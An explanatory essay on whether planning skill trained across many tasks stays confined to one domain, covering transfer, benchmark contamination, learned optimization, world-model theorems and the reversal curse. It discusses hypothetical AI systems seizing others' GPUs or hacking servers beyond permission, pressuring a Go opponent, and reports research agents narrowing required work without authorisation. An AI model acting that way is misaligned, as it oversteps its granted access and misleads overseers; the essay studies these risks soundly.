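# Whether general reasoning skill trained across many tasks can stay confined to one domain

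## What would it mean for reasoning skill to be confined to one domain?

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but it could only play chess. Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky point out in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* that it could not even play checkers. A single large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can play chess, plan a trip to Lisbon and draft a contract for the sale of a house, though not all equally well. *LLM CHESS* (2025) tested more than 50 language models at chess and rated OpenAI's o3 model, at its low reasoning setting, at 758, about the strength of a beginner.

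Deep Blue's construction confined it to chess. Its program represented a chessboard and the moves on it, so nobody could even have asked it a question about contracts. Nothing in the language model's construction confines it to contracts in this way. It drafts one because a user asked for one, and the next message can ask for something else. A case between these two is harder to judge. Suppose a company trains a language model on a great deal of machine-learning research, until it plans and carries out projects as well as a good scientist. The model has also absorbed text about nearly everything else. It may have learned to plan in general, or only to plan machine-learning research.

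### Domains, transfer and general skill

A *domain* is a family of tasks that share subject matter and methods, such as chess, tax law or machine-learning research. A system's *training distribution* is the range of examples and tasks it was trained on and how often each appeared. A system can meet something unfamiliar without leaving its domain. For example, a board with pieces scattered on random squares still belongs to chess, but it would be unfamiliar to a system trained on records of real games, because almost none of them contain anything like it.

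Long before language models existed, psychologists studied *transfer*, a change in performance on one kind of task caused by training on another. In *Transfer of Learning*, Perkins and Salomon (1992) give the example of a garage mechanic who repairs a new model of car with a familiar sort of engine, which is near transfer. A chess player who applies the principle of controlling the centre to politics or investment shows far transfer. Transfer can also be zero, or negative, as when language learners keep the word order of their mother tongue. Perkins and Salomon warn that "near" and "far" do not rest on a strict measure of distance. *When and where do we apply what we learn?* (2002) lists nine separate dimensions of transfer and rejects a single figure for the size of far transfer. Distance is even harder to judge for machines, because tasks that look alike to a person may be far apart for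 the training process. One result can be *jaggedness*, which means large differences in a model's ability between tasks that people find about equally hard.

*General reasoning skill* is the ability to set subgoals, find missing information, and make and revise plans in any subject. In *Context-dependent consequentialism*, a dialogue on an AI safety research forum, Jeremy Gillen and mattmacdermott discuss an AI system that can complete a six-month machine-learning project. Such a system would have to identify an objective, break it into parts, plan towards them, test its ideas and revise them, and none of these steps is specific to machine learning. Gillen infers that a planner this capable would be general, but mattmacdermott does not.

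mattmacdermott thinks breadth of knowledge and breadth of planning are "probably two different axes". A model might understand how someone could seize extra GPUs, the chips on which AI systems run, without ever using that knowledge when it plans. Its way of choosing what to do might also vary by subject. For example, it might look several moves ahead in chess but tell jokes by repeating old ones. Such a joke is a *learned habit* (also called amortised computation), a response or step of reasoning that the model stored during training and reuses without working it out again. *General-purpose search*, at the other extreme, is a planning procedure that accepts many different goals and problems as input and looks for a solution to each. Gillen places systems on a spectrum between memorised plans and planning on the spot, and a real system may well do some of both.

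### Three ways to stay inside a domain

An accounting firm deploys an assistant for tax questions and asks it to get more clients to file before the deadline. A marketing campaign would do this well, with a message for each group of clients, a budget and a schedule of letters and advertisements. The assistant instead writes checklists and explains the penalties for late filing. There are three quite different explanations for why it doesn't produce a campaign.

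The assistant may face a *limit of ability*, meaning that it stays within tax because it would perform badly elsewhere. When the firm asks outright for a marketing campaign, the assistant produces a plan with advertisements running after the deadline and a budget that does not add up. It may still know a good deal about marketing, enough to define the terms and describe famous campaigns.

Under a *limit of consideration*, the assistant can write a good marketing campaign on request. But when it plans towards early filing, it generates only tax options, although no rule excludes marketing. This is how mattmacdermott imagines the research system: if getting more GPUs was absent from its training data, "it just wouldn't think to do it".

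Under a *limit of context*, the assistant could plan the campaign and could arrive at the idea unaided, but its instructions, goals or surroundings do not lead it there. The firm's standing instructions may limit it to tax advice, for example. In the GPU example, the system would be able to hack into a server for more computing power but have no reason to. Companies that use a written instruction to fit a general model to one job rely on a limit of context, which does not always hold. *OffTopicEval* (2025) measured whether models assigned a specific purpose declined questions outside it. Every model fell far short of doing so reliably, though extra reminders in the prompt helped.

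In ordinary use the three assistants behave alike. To tell them apart, someone has to change what the assistant is asked or told:

| What the tester does | Limit of ability | Limit of consideration | Limit of context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifts all restrictions and asks outright for a marketing campaign | Poor plan | Good plan | Good plan |
| Lifts all restrictions and asks only for earlier filing | No workable campaign | No campaign until someone suggests one | Proposes a campaign unprompted |
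| Leaves the assistant as the firm deployed it | Tax work only | Tax work only | Tax work only |

Each test can mislead. One poor plan may be bad luck, which is a reason to report *Pass@N*, the share of problems a model solves at least once in N attempts. A model may also hold back, which an outsider can mistake for inability. It is even harder to establish that an idea never came up, because the assistant may have considered a campaign and rejected it without showing this in its answer.

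A hint is the most useful tool here, and it has already been used with people. Perkins and Salomon describe experiments with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving rings between pegs, and a second puzzle with the same logic, told as a story about monsters passing globes to one another. People who had worked on one puzzle usually did not recognise the connection, so they did not carry their strategies over to the other. They could do so once someone pointed out the connection.

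The distinction matters in practice because these limits end under different conditions. A limit of ability holds whatever the system is asked to do and whatever goals it has, at least until someone trains it further or gives it better tools. A limit of context holds only while the context stays the same, so a new instruction can end it, as can a goal that the system can't achieve through tax work alone. A limit of consideration is somewhere in between, and a single document that mentions the option the system hasn't considered might remove it.

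Much then depends on the kind of goals the system has. *Context-dependent consequentialism* opens by distinguishing a system that works towards one fixed goal in all contexts from one that can pursue goals but whose choice of goal, if any, varies with the context. A system with one fixed goal just happens to be pursuing it in the tax office, and leaving tax work behind is always a possible strategy.

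Safety testing also depends on whether the skill is confined. Bostrom and Yudkowsky contrast AI systems with nuclear reactors, where engineers can list the events that might go wrong and design for each. They argue that when an AI system acts in contexts its designers never foresaw, engineers cannot check its behaviour in every setting and would have to verify what it is trying to do. If an assistant's reasoning skill is general, a firm that has tested it on ten thousand tax questions has examined only a small part of what it can do.

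### How a language model gets its skills

Developers make a language model in stages. They begin with a neural network, in effect a very large set of adjustable numbers, and text that may amount to a large share of the internet. The network predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in the text, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers so that the network gives the actual next token a higher probability. This produces a *base model*. Because the text covers tax law, advertising, chess and most other things people write about, a base model has broad knowledge from the start.

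In *supervised fine-tuning*, the model trains further by imitating examples, such as helpful answers to everyday questions or long, written-out solutions to hard problems. Helen Toner notes in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026* that the Chinese company DeepSeek had its R1 model imitate thousands of such solutions before the next stage of training.

In that stage, *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, the model learns from whether its answers are accepted rather than by copying examples. It receives a problem and writes out a chain of reasoning that ends in an answer. An automatic check accepts or rejects the answer, for instance by running tests on code. Training makes the reasoning behind accepted answers more likely and the reasoning behind rejected ones less likely, and the cycle repeats at enormous scale. Toner explains that developers concentrated on mathematics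 and coding mainly because computers can grade those answers in bulk. A proposed chemical synthesis also has a right answer, but confirming it takes a laboratory.

The models Toner described in 2025 had broad knowledge from text but had practised hard problem-solving mainly in a few subjects where answers were easy to grade. Companies were already trying to add more subjects. Some of what the models learned in mathematics and code, such as noticing a mistake and going back, or splitting a problem into smaller ones, looks useful in any subject. Toner left open how far such skills would transfer to other subjects.

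### Why a good score in a new domain proves little

One of Toner's examples shows how hard it is to judge spillover from outside. OpenAI's Deep Research, which searches the web and writes reports, won strong reviews for work quite unlike mathematics or code, but OpenAI said that it had also trained the model on new browsing tasks made for the purpose. The success may reflect transfer, with the underlying model already reasoning well enough to need only a little of this practice, or it may reflect a great deal of practice. Toner could not tell which, because OpenAI had made so little about the training public.

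Developers of commercial models often do not name the sources of their data, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) adds that the size of training sets has made it harder to tell familiar material from unfamiliar. Researchers use the term *contamination* when test material gets into training data. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) distinguishes exact copies of test questions, paraphrases of them, and other questions of the same kind. The last of these is especially troublesome for anyone studying transfer, because a model that has practised a thousand similar tasks is not in a new domain, even if every test question is new to it.

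The extent of the problem can be measured in Olmo 3, a language model whose training data is public. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched all of its later-stage data and a 1% sample of its original text for equivalents of test questions. They counted two items as equivalent if learning to solve one is enough to solve the other, however different the wording. They found equivalents for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a test set drawn from programming contests, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. The data also contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test questions in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, an error the Olmo team has since fixed. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the equivalents.

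The same researchers then trained models on equivalents of half the questions in a test, and accuracy on the other half rose by up to 22 percentage points. At the contamination rate they estimate to be realistic, about 4 items in 10,000, the gain was still 10 to 11 points on MuSR, a reasoning test. Scores on related tests mostly did not improve, but this comparison is limited because Olmo 3 scored near chance on one related test, and another had science questions while the original had logic puzzles. Still, anyone who saw only the original test's score would have concluded that the model had become better at reasoning in general. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes from the wider literature that many high scores may be sound, but one can rarely rule out contamination.

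Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) consists of 100 program-generated positions that appear in no other source. When it was published in December 2025, no leading model reached 40%, while the two best of five rated human players scored 75% on a sample. Because the positions were new, the models could not have seen them in training, but they may still have practiced extensively on other chess puzzles.

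In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) tested models on three kinds of position, from most to least familiar: well-known openings, positions reached after ten random moves by each side, and boards with pieces scattered at random. Claude Opus 4.6, with extended reasoning switched off, proposed illegal moves in 2.2%, 17% and 72% of them respectively. The rules are the same on every board, and a specialised chess engine made no illegal moves. Some of Claude's errors were moves written in faulty notation. With more reasoning, GPT-5's moves on the scattered boards weakened its position about 65% less on average. But models still did worse on less familiar positions, and a test made up of standard openings would not have shown this.

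Researchers can get a cleaner comparison by taking two copies of one model and training only one on the domain in question. Both copies have the same earlier training, even if its contents are unknown, so the added training accounts for the difference between them. Spiesberger and colleagues used this design to study Qwen models, whose original training data are not public.

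## Why would planning learned on many tasks work on any task?

People can take on almost any goal and work out how to reach it. John Wentworth (2022), in *What's General-Purpose Search*, bases an argument about AI on this observation. His example is a man named Benito, who over a couple of years had to build a prototype of an office, find housing for 13 people at two days' notice, ship books abroad in time for Christmas and set moderation policies for an online forum. Benito did most of these jobs only once, but did them decently. Wentworth thinks people must have some way of planning that isn't tied to any one subject, and that training on varied problems would tend to give AI systems one too.

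### A search that accepts new goals

General-purpose search, in Wentworth's sense, has to handle a fairly broad range of goals but not every possible problem. It covers only the planning part of problem-solving, which is separate from gathering information, learning how things work and carrying out the plan. Even a system with excellent search would therefore plan badly in a subject it knew nothing about.

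The goal is an input to the search, so a program that finds the way from Los Angeles to Seattle can also find the way from Boston to Chicago if someone types in those cities. Wentworth calls such a search *retargetable*. The search can also take its own intermediate steps as goals. There are far too many routes from Los Angeles to Seattle to list and compare, so a good program breaks the trip at places along the way, such as Sacramento or Portland, and uses the same procedure to find a route for each leg.

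The program still needs a rule of thumb, or heuristic, for which legs to examine first. One general way to make one is to drop some of the problem's constraints and use the solution to the easier problem as a guide. Here the program can drop the requirement to stay on roads, so that the shortest route is a straight line. Suppose it has found that Los Angeles is 385 miles by road from Sacramento and 270 from Las Vegas. In a straight line, Seattle is roughly 625 miles from Sacramento and 870 from Las Vegas. The totals are 1,010 and 1,140 miles, so the program explores Sacramento first, although Las Vegas is closer to Los Angeles. Since no road is shorter than a straight line, any route through Las Vegas must be at least 1,140 miles long, and the program can discard Las Vegas once it has a complete route shorter than that. This is roughly how a standard algorithm called A* works.

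Housing Benito's 13 guests is a very different problem, but the same steps apply. At two days' notice, free beds are probably the hardest to find, so he first ignores everything else. Say this leaves one large hotel and several small houses. He then brings back the budget, which rules out the hotel. No house sleeps 13, so he splits the group into eight and five, and each half is a smaller version of the original problem. Finally, he brings back location and looks for two houses close together. He also has to arrange a ride between them, which is route-finding again.

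The steps carried over from one problem to the other, but the knowledge did not. Benito had to know that beds would run out before money did. Leon Lang made a similar point in a reply to Wentworth. He doubted that "relax the problem" is a clear instruction, because you already need a good sense of how a problem is put together to know what to drop.

Wentworth responds to the need for special knowledge by arguing that rules of thumb usually depend more on the environment than on the goal. Someone short of time can start from the calendar whether they are planning a grocery trip, a holiday or a workout. But he also notes that a rule of thumb based on straight-line distance is of little use for moderating an online debate. He finds it plausible that a trained system would have a general way of making new rules of thumb, but also that it would rely on a stock of rules suited to its environment.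 The difference matters a lot for confinement, because a system that can make new rules could plan in a new subject once it had learned the facts. One with only a fixed stock could accept many new goals in its own domain and still be unable to plan outside it.

### One planner or many separate solutions

Wentworth's main reason for expecting such a search in trained systems comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). Training tends to favour simple solutions, and a planner can store a lot of behaviour very compactly. The paper's example is a long, complicated maze, where a list of every turn takes up much more space than a procedure for solving mazes. Training on a single maze might therefore produce a system that can solve any maze.

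That system would still only solve mazes. A procedure that also finds housing is no cheaper for someone who has nothing but mazes to solve, so the argument needs varied training tasks to get any further. Hubinger and colleagues describe the effect of variety with a toy model. Training has a budget of P bits, where each bit halves the set of behaviours still in the running. There are N situations, each of which calls for completely different behaviour. Training can spend the whole budget on ready-made responses, divided among the N situations. Or it can spend part of the budget, f(x), on a planner that contributes x bits of its own in whatever situation it meets. Each situation then receives

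(P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose a system has a capacity of 1,000 bits, and a planner uses 400 of them and contributes 50 bits to each situation. With five situations, ready-made responses alone provide 200 bits per situation, and adding the planner lowers this to 170. With 100 situations, adding the planner raises it from 10 bits to 56. With these numbers, the planner helps when there are more than eight situations.

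The model assumes that the situations have nothing in common. Where one learned rule helps in many of them, ready-made responses work better than the formula predicts. The model also assumes that learning the planner takes the same amount of training however many situations there are, because optimization is a general procedure that looks the same everywhere. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that this is only roughly true, but the second assumption comes close to presupposing the claim in dispute. If planning in tax law needs different rules of thumb from planning in chess, every added domain increases the training the planner needs, and training may produce one that works only in the domains it covered.

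Other pressures make a network less likely to learn to plan at all. Some tasks, such as tic-tac-toe, need only a few simple rules rather than planning. A penalty on running time favours answers worked out in advance. Training also improves a network in small steps, so it may not produce a planner if a partial one doesn't help. Hubinger and colleagues suggest restricting the training tasks to make learned search less likely.

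Ivan Vendrov found much of Wentworth's post convincing but rejected the compression step. Vendrov argued that the usual training methods favour networks whose internal numbers are small, which is not the same as favouring short descriptions. If training favoured compact solutions, it should be possible to shrink GPT-3, a language model from 2020, to a tenth or a hundredth of its size, but Vendrov wrote that performance fell dramatically after a reduction of about half. Lucius Bushnaq replied that a tenfold reduction was too much to expect, and that a network's spare capacity may be spread over many numbers, in which case deleting some of them would not remove it.

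Vendrov also thought that solving subproblems with the same procedure helps only networks that feed their results back into themselves, not the transformers behind language models. This objection is somewhat weaker now because reasoning models write out intermediate steps that become part of their input.

Thane Ruthenis argued that a system constantly facing problems it could not have memorised has to work out its answers, and that if failure is fatal, this creates direct pressure towards generality. This argument doesn't depend on compactness, and Wentworth agreed that his post had missed it.

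### How much do trained systems search?

In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, an earlier post, Wentworth proposed finding the search process inside an AI system and pointing it at a safe goal. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that there would probably be no such process to find. He considered the idea that one exists a very specific claim about how intelligence works, with only weak arguments in its favour. He also thought search would require too much computation. A model that can carry out 10¹⁵ operations cannot compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten, but then most of the skill lies in coming up with those ten.

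Wentworth answered that Shah was describing guess-and-check, whereas A* uses rules of thumb to avoid examining most plans. Shah knew this, but pointed out that such rules are specific to a setting and a goal. A system that always pursues the same goal would do better with rules made for that goal, so he asked why training would give it a search that accepts other goals. Wentworth replied that he pictured the search as one part of a larger system, which constantly gives it new goals because every subproblem is a new goal.

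Shah granted that a trained system could work like this, and that his point about efficiency did not clearly apply to it. He still expected training to fit real systems much more closely to their own domains, and thought they would search only a little. Wentworth himself had said that most people act mostly from stored habits and seldom use their general search. Both agreed that the design was possible, but neither had measurements from a trained model showing how common it would be.

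A different commenter gave the example of Stockfish, a chess program that combines search with rules for judging which moves are likely to win. If someone wanted it to maximise its number of pawns instead, neither those rules nor its table of solved endgames would help. The rules therefore depend heavily on the goal, even when the board and the moves stay the same. Two people replied that systems this specialised would not be the general AI they were worried about. That may be a good answer in a discussion of the most dangerous systems, but in giving it they accept that a very strong planner can be narrow.

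### The argument from human evolution

Human evolution selected for success at one set of problems and produced minds that could handle very different ones. In *General intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky contrasts humans with bees, which are born able to build hives, and beavers, which have an instinct for dams. Humans aren't born knowing how to build skyscrapers, but they can combine the ideas of hive and dam and picture an enormous dam strengthened inside by a honeycomb. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares similarly point out in *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book, that our ancient ancestors rarely faced an engineering problem harder than making a spear, yet their descendants built moon rockets.

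Yudkowsky infers that tasks that look unrelated must share hidden subproblems. A smith and a ship's captain, whose work would seem to have little in common to an ancient Greek, both have to combine small actions into longer sequences and correct their movements as they go. A brain that gets better at these things gets better at both jobs, and at many others. He expects people to underestimate such overlaps because the differences between ships and anvils are easier to see than the shared mental work.

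At one extreme, Yudkowsky writes, confining an AI to a domain would be like building one that can drive blue cars but not red ones. Preventing the second skill would take extra design work, and if that work failed, the system could drive red cars. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, is at the other extreme. It could represent only Go positions and moves, so it could not phone Lee in the middle of the night to make him play worse the next day. A sufficiently general AI with the same goal might learn about phones, sleep and people, and find this plan. Yudkowsky does not claim that every domain is as hard to separate as red cars are from blue ones. He notes that some people seriously predicted that superhuman Go would require general AI, and they were wrong.

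However, evolution produced a general ability to learn. Engineers study for years before they design a skyscraper, and Yudkowsky and Soares recommend judging generality by how much a mind learns, not how much it knows. The human case therefore gives less support to the idea that a system trained to plan research could plan well in a domain it had not yet learned. A language model starts with an advantage, because its training text covers most domains. Yet in *Isn’t ChatGPT already a general intelligence?*, another page of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares allow that current AIs may lack some important part of general intelligence and make up for it with massive practice and memorisation.

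It is also unclear which feature of the brain made the difference. Quintin Pope, in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, thinks human brains probably differ from other primates' mainly in scale. If so, evolution enlarged an existing learning system, and the result is little evidence about whether training favours a compact planner. *Evolution of Domain-Generality* accepts that humans could not have evolved purely as general-purpose problem solvers, because specialised systems supply a built-in sense of what is relevant, but it proposes that general abilities evolved as well.

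### What the theorems prove

Researchers at Google DeepMind have proved two theorems showing that any agent that copes well enough with varied demands must have learned how its environment works, whatever the agent's design or training.

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers an agent that makes one decision and receives a score, which depends on the decision and on variables in the environment that affect one another. The agent has to keep deciding well when it knows how these variables have been changed, for instance when someone has fixed one at a certain value. For example, a doctor who sorts patients by risk might move to a ward where everyone has received a new treatment. To do well there without trial and error, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases cause symptoms.

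The proof recovers this knowledge from the agent's decisions. Suppose an agent takes an umbrella whenever rain is more likely than not. Someone makes it rain with probability q and otherwise leaves the weather alone, and the agent starts taking the umbrella when q passes 0.375. At that point the total chance of rain is one half. If p is the agent's forecast of the chance of rain on an ordinary day, then 0.375 + 0.625p = 0.5, so p is 0.2.

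If an agent decides optimally under all such changes and all random mixtures of them, its decisions determine the full causal model of the variables that influence the score, including which variables affect which and with what probabilities. Real agents fall short of the best expected score by some amount δ, called regret, so their decisions determine only an approximate model. Its errors are proportional to δ while δ is small, and weak causal links may be missing from it. Richens and Everitt also prove that, conversely, an approximately correct causal model is enough to find good decisions for any other way of scoring outcomes in the same environment.

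These results hold for almost all environments that meet two conditions. The best decision must depend on the environment's probabilities, and the decision must not affect the variables that determine the score, just as carrying an umbrella does not affect the weather. The second condition excludes most planning, because planned actions are meant to change something. Richens and Everitt expected that others could remove this condition, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper that, judging by its title, extends the result to agents "even under mediation", that is, when decisions do affect those variables.

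In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) study actions that change the environment, and they vary the agent's goals. They assume that the environment has a finite number of states and that its rules never change. The agent has at least two actions, always sees the current state, and can get from any state to any other. A goal consists of up to n subgoals in order, or a choice between several such sequences. For example, a robot may have to either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer. For every goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

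Let P be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. When n is greater than 1, the agent's choices determine an estimate of P with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If P is 0.5, δ is 0.1 and n is 101, the error is at most about 0.07. An agent with a δ of 0.9, which may fail to reach most of its goals, has the same error bound if n is 901. But for a rare event with a P of 0.001, the first agent's estimate could be wrong by nearly five times the true value, so a competent agent can still know little about unlikely outcomes.

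The estimates come from either-or goals. For instance, a robot could choose between a goal it reaches if a door opens at most 30 times in 100 tries and one it reaches if the door opens more than 30 times. Its choice shows which outcome it treats as more likely, and varying the threshold until the choice switches gives the door's approximate chance of opening. The goals must involve long sequences of actions, since an agent that only has to reach goals with its next action can be optimal without learning these probabilities, as Richens and colleagues prove.

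They also tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's main assumption. The method still recovered the environment's probabilities with a low average error, and the error shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

This supports Wentworth's claim that a system can take on new goals, within limits. The proof needs competence at only n of the possible goals, and the knowledge this implies would in principle be enough to plan for any other goal in the environment. But the environment is fixed. An agent that has mastered every goal on a Go board must know how stones behave, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it to know anything about telephones. Richens and Everitt also consider only changes within one environment, and they explicitly exclude changes to the set of variables.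 One could treat the whole world as a single environment, but the theorem would then have to assume an agent that is already competent at goals involving telephones, tax law and everything else it is supposed to have learned about.

Even inside its environment, an agent may not use what it knows to plan. Richens and colleagues note that they proved only that the agent's behaviour encodes a world model. A large collection of learned habits could produce the same behaviour.

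## Could an agent plan well in one domain and not in another it understands?

An agent can know a lot about a subject and never use that knowledge when it plans. Theorems about world models leave this possibility open, and it is the main point of dispute between Gillen and mattmacdermott (Matt MacDermott). In their example, an AI system partway through a six-month machine-learning project needs more computing power than its developers gave it. It knows that other people's servers have GPUs and how someone might get access to them, with or without permission. The question is whether it would try.

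Gillen breaks the behaviour into steps. The system realises it needs more computing power, looks for sources, finds some GPUs and tries several ways of getting access. If they all fail, it looks for another source or a way to manage without the extra computing power. People deal with most obstacles this way, and Gillen expects a system that is good enough at research to do the same. MacDermott thinks the system might never start this process.

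### Knowing about something without planning over it

Gillen first took MacDermott to mean a planner with a built-in prohibition, which would think of taking the GPUs and then rule it out. Gillen agreed that such a system could exist and keep its prohibition, but thought that giving it the right prohibitions would be about as hard as giving it the right goals.

MacDermott had in mind a different kind of system, one that learns by imitating human researchers. It picks up their tactics and learns to combine them, so it can find strategies that none of them used. Nobody knows how far beyond their strategies it would go. MacDermott finds it plausible that it would only combine humanlike tactics in new ways, and possibly none of those combinations would lead it to other people's GPUs.

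To illustrate his two axes, breadth of knowledge and breadth of planning, he imagines a language model that understands almost everything but can't keep a research project on track. Its developers fine-tune it on research until it can. It also invents new research strategies using knowledge from other fields. Some of these strategies are unwelcome, perhaps including hacking into servers to get GPUs, and the developers catch and penalise only some of those. Still, the model never starts searching through everything it knows for ways to reach its goal.

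The story shows that it is logically possible for a program to be skilled at research without fully general planning, and Gillen agrees, but the story doesn't show that training is likely to produce such a program.

Recent models can understand a problem and still plan badly for it. In *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026), four models managed an importer's stock for 26 simulated weeks while hidden problems, such as port congestion or a failing supplier, came and went. Each week the models had to write down what they thought was happening. They identified 84–88% of the problems, typically within a week. Yet two of the four did worse overall than a simple ordering rule that didn't use any of the warning signs, even though those two were slightly faster than the other two at naming the problems. Some orders were too small or too late, and some protective measures cost more than they saved.

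So a model can understand a situation and still plan badly for it. But these models were trying to plan around the port and the supplier, so what limited them was ability. MacDermott's research system is instead limited in what it considers when it plans, and *STOCKTAKE* gives no direct evidence for that kind of limit.

### Noticing what is missing

Gillen accepts the two axes for less capable systems but thinks they converge as systems improve. Researchers constantly run into questions they can't answer, so they notice what they don't know, find it out and use it in the next part of the plan. A system that can do research must have practised this in thousands of contexts, and Gillen argues it must have learned a version that works nearly everywhere. Otherwise it would fail at new research, where nobody knows in advance what knowledge will be missing.

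Gillen would find it strange if a planner that looked for useful facts could not retrieve those stored elsewhere in the same system, since retrieving them would have helped so often in training. The habit of retrieving them might have *overfit*, meaning that it fits the training tasks too closely and fails for some unusual set of goals. But if the system can discover things that no human knows, Gillen thinks the habit can't have overfit by much.

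Li, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Acting*, measured a simple habit related to this one. They asked models which outside tools a task required, such as a source of live data, and separately observed which tools the models used. On tasks that were impossible without tools, the standard version of Qwen3-235B scored 98.7 out of 100 for naming the right tools but only 57.3 for using them. The reasoning version scored 97.7 and 97.2. Gillen would expect this result, but the gap doesn't always close. On tasks that needed tools for only some of the steps, GPT-5, also a reasoning model, scored 86.0 for naming them and 36.6 for using them. The tools were already available, so the experiment did not test whether a model would look for something it hadn't been offered.

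Gillen's argument works well once the system is asking where it could find more computing power. It is weaker before that point, because a researcher who is short of GPUs can instead run a smaller experiment or choose a method that needs less computing power, and records of research contain many examples of this. *Into the Unknown* (2026) examined 64 submissions from AI research agents and found that the agents repeatedly, and without authorisation, replaced required work with fewer experiments, an easier comparison or a narrower objective. An agent with this habit might shrink the project without ever considering where else it could find GPUs.

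### Habits that add up to planning

MacDermott's doubts come partly from his view that AI systems seem to improve mostly by storing more useful computation. He compares two chess programs that look ahead in the same way, but one judges positions with a few hand-written rules and the other with excellent estimates it learned in training. The second program is much better at pursuing a win, but its method is no more goal-directed. A research agent might likewise improve because its habits get better and fit together better, while its search stays as narrow as before.

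Gillen replies that stored answers help least when a completely new obstacle appears. He calls planning that still works in such cases *robust planning*, and he thought language models mostly lacked it when the two were writing. For example, when given an easy variation on a well-known riddle, the models tended to give the answer to the original. Gillen thought that written reasoning, as in OpenAI's o1 model, might provide robust planning. But then the reasoning would be an algorithm running on top of the network, and it could generalise quite differently from the network. If many habits together produce robust planning, he would treat the whole as a planner.

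MacDermott suggested the crux was whether competent goal-directed behaviour requires more goal-directed algorithms inside the system, or only better execution of the same kind. Gillen thought it required them by definition, because he counts any algorithm that keeps working towards a result despite new obstacles as goal-directed. But we can't work out what happens with the GPUs from a definition. A system might have overcome hundreds of new obstacles, all of them in research. Gillen says an observer would have to know the system's history and see it overcome a diverse range of new obstacles before calling it robust.

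Gillen said he could find more than ten parts of any truly novel six-month project that are further from the training data than the steps for getting GPUs. If the system can manage those parts, he argued, the GPU steps can't be too unfamiliar for it. MacDermott had no refutation and wanted time to think. Both knew that "different" was not well defined here. The relevant differences depend on which situations the training process treats as similar, and so on its *inductive biases*, the kinds of solution it tends to favour. Gillen later argued that these biases hardly matter when a system trains on millions of very diverse scenarios, because almost any useful learning process would then find the general patterns. MacDermott thought they mattered a great deal.

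Gillen's argument does rule out a fixed limit on how far a research system can go from its training data, but it doesn't show that the system can do everything closer to that data. A new method for training neural networks may be very unlike anything in the data, but the system has had a lot of practice searching for new methods and may have had none searching for someone else's GPUs. In one well-studied case, a model knows a fact but fails at a task that seems, to a person, to require almost nothing more.

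### The reversal curse

MacDermott says that a system that stored its knowledge as a long list of statements and had unlimited time could easily learn to read through the whole list for anything useful. Language models don't work like that. GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name Tom Cruise when asked for her son. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) reports that when GPT-4 was asked about 1,000 celebrities, it identified a parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it identified the celebrity only 33% of the time.

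GPT-4 may have seen few texts that mention the parent first. To control for this, Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on facts about invented people, such as a composer named Uriah Hawthorne. When the training sentences put the description before the name, the model could supply the name from the description 96.7% of the time, but the description from the name only 0.1% of the time. When the training sentences put the name first, the model, given the description, assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random one. Models could reverse a fact when it was in the prompt.

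MacDermott argued that a model with the reversal curse would find it much easier to plan how to convince Tom Cruise that you know his mother than to plan how to convince Mary Lee Pfeiffer that you know her son. Both plans rely on the same fact, but the model would recall it only in the first case. He asked whether Gillen really thought that training a model to act as an agent would remove this difference.

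Gillen compares an agent that understands a domain but plans poorly in it to a person who can recite the alphabet forwards but not quickly backwards. He thinks the knowledge a plan needs may be hard to retrieve, but the procedure for trying to make a plan is always available. That procedure includes tricks that work in any subject, such as trying to remember something by thinking of 100 related things.

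Models from 2025 still have the reversal curse, at least for facts they have just learned. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained Google's Gemma 3 4B model with ordinary next-token prediction. Its accuracy on reversed facts was close to zero, although the training data contained many other facts in both directions. When the model also had to fill in hidden words during training, it reached 45% on reversed facts about invented celebrities. Even then, it seemed to store each fact and its reverse separately.

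The gap is much smaller for facts that leading models learned in their original training. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They first checked whether a model had stored a fact by giving it the original text up to the missing words. Without extended reasoning, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts when asked in the original direction and 74% in reverse. Reasoning reduced the gap from 9 percentage points to 2. Reverse questions were no harder than direct ones when the models could choose from a list of answers. In October 2026, *Distilling Directional Verification* described a similar split in models that struggled to name a parent's child but could recognise the relation from child to parent. The main problem in these models is therefore recall, and reasoning solves much of it.

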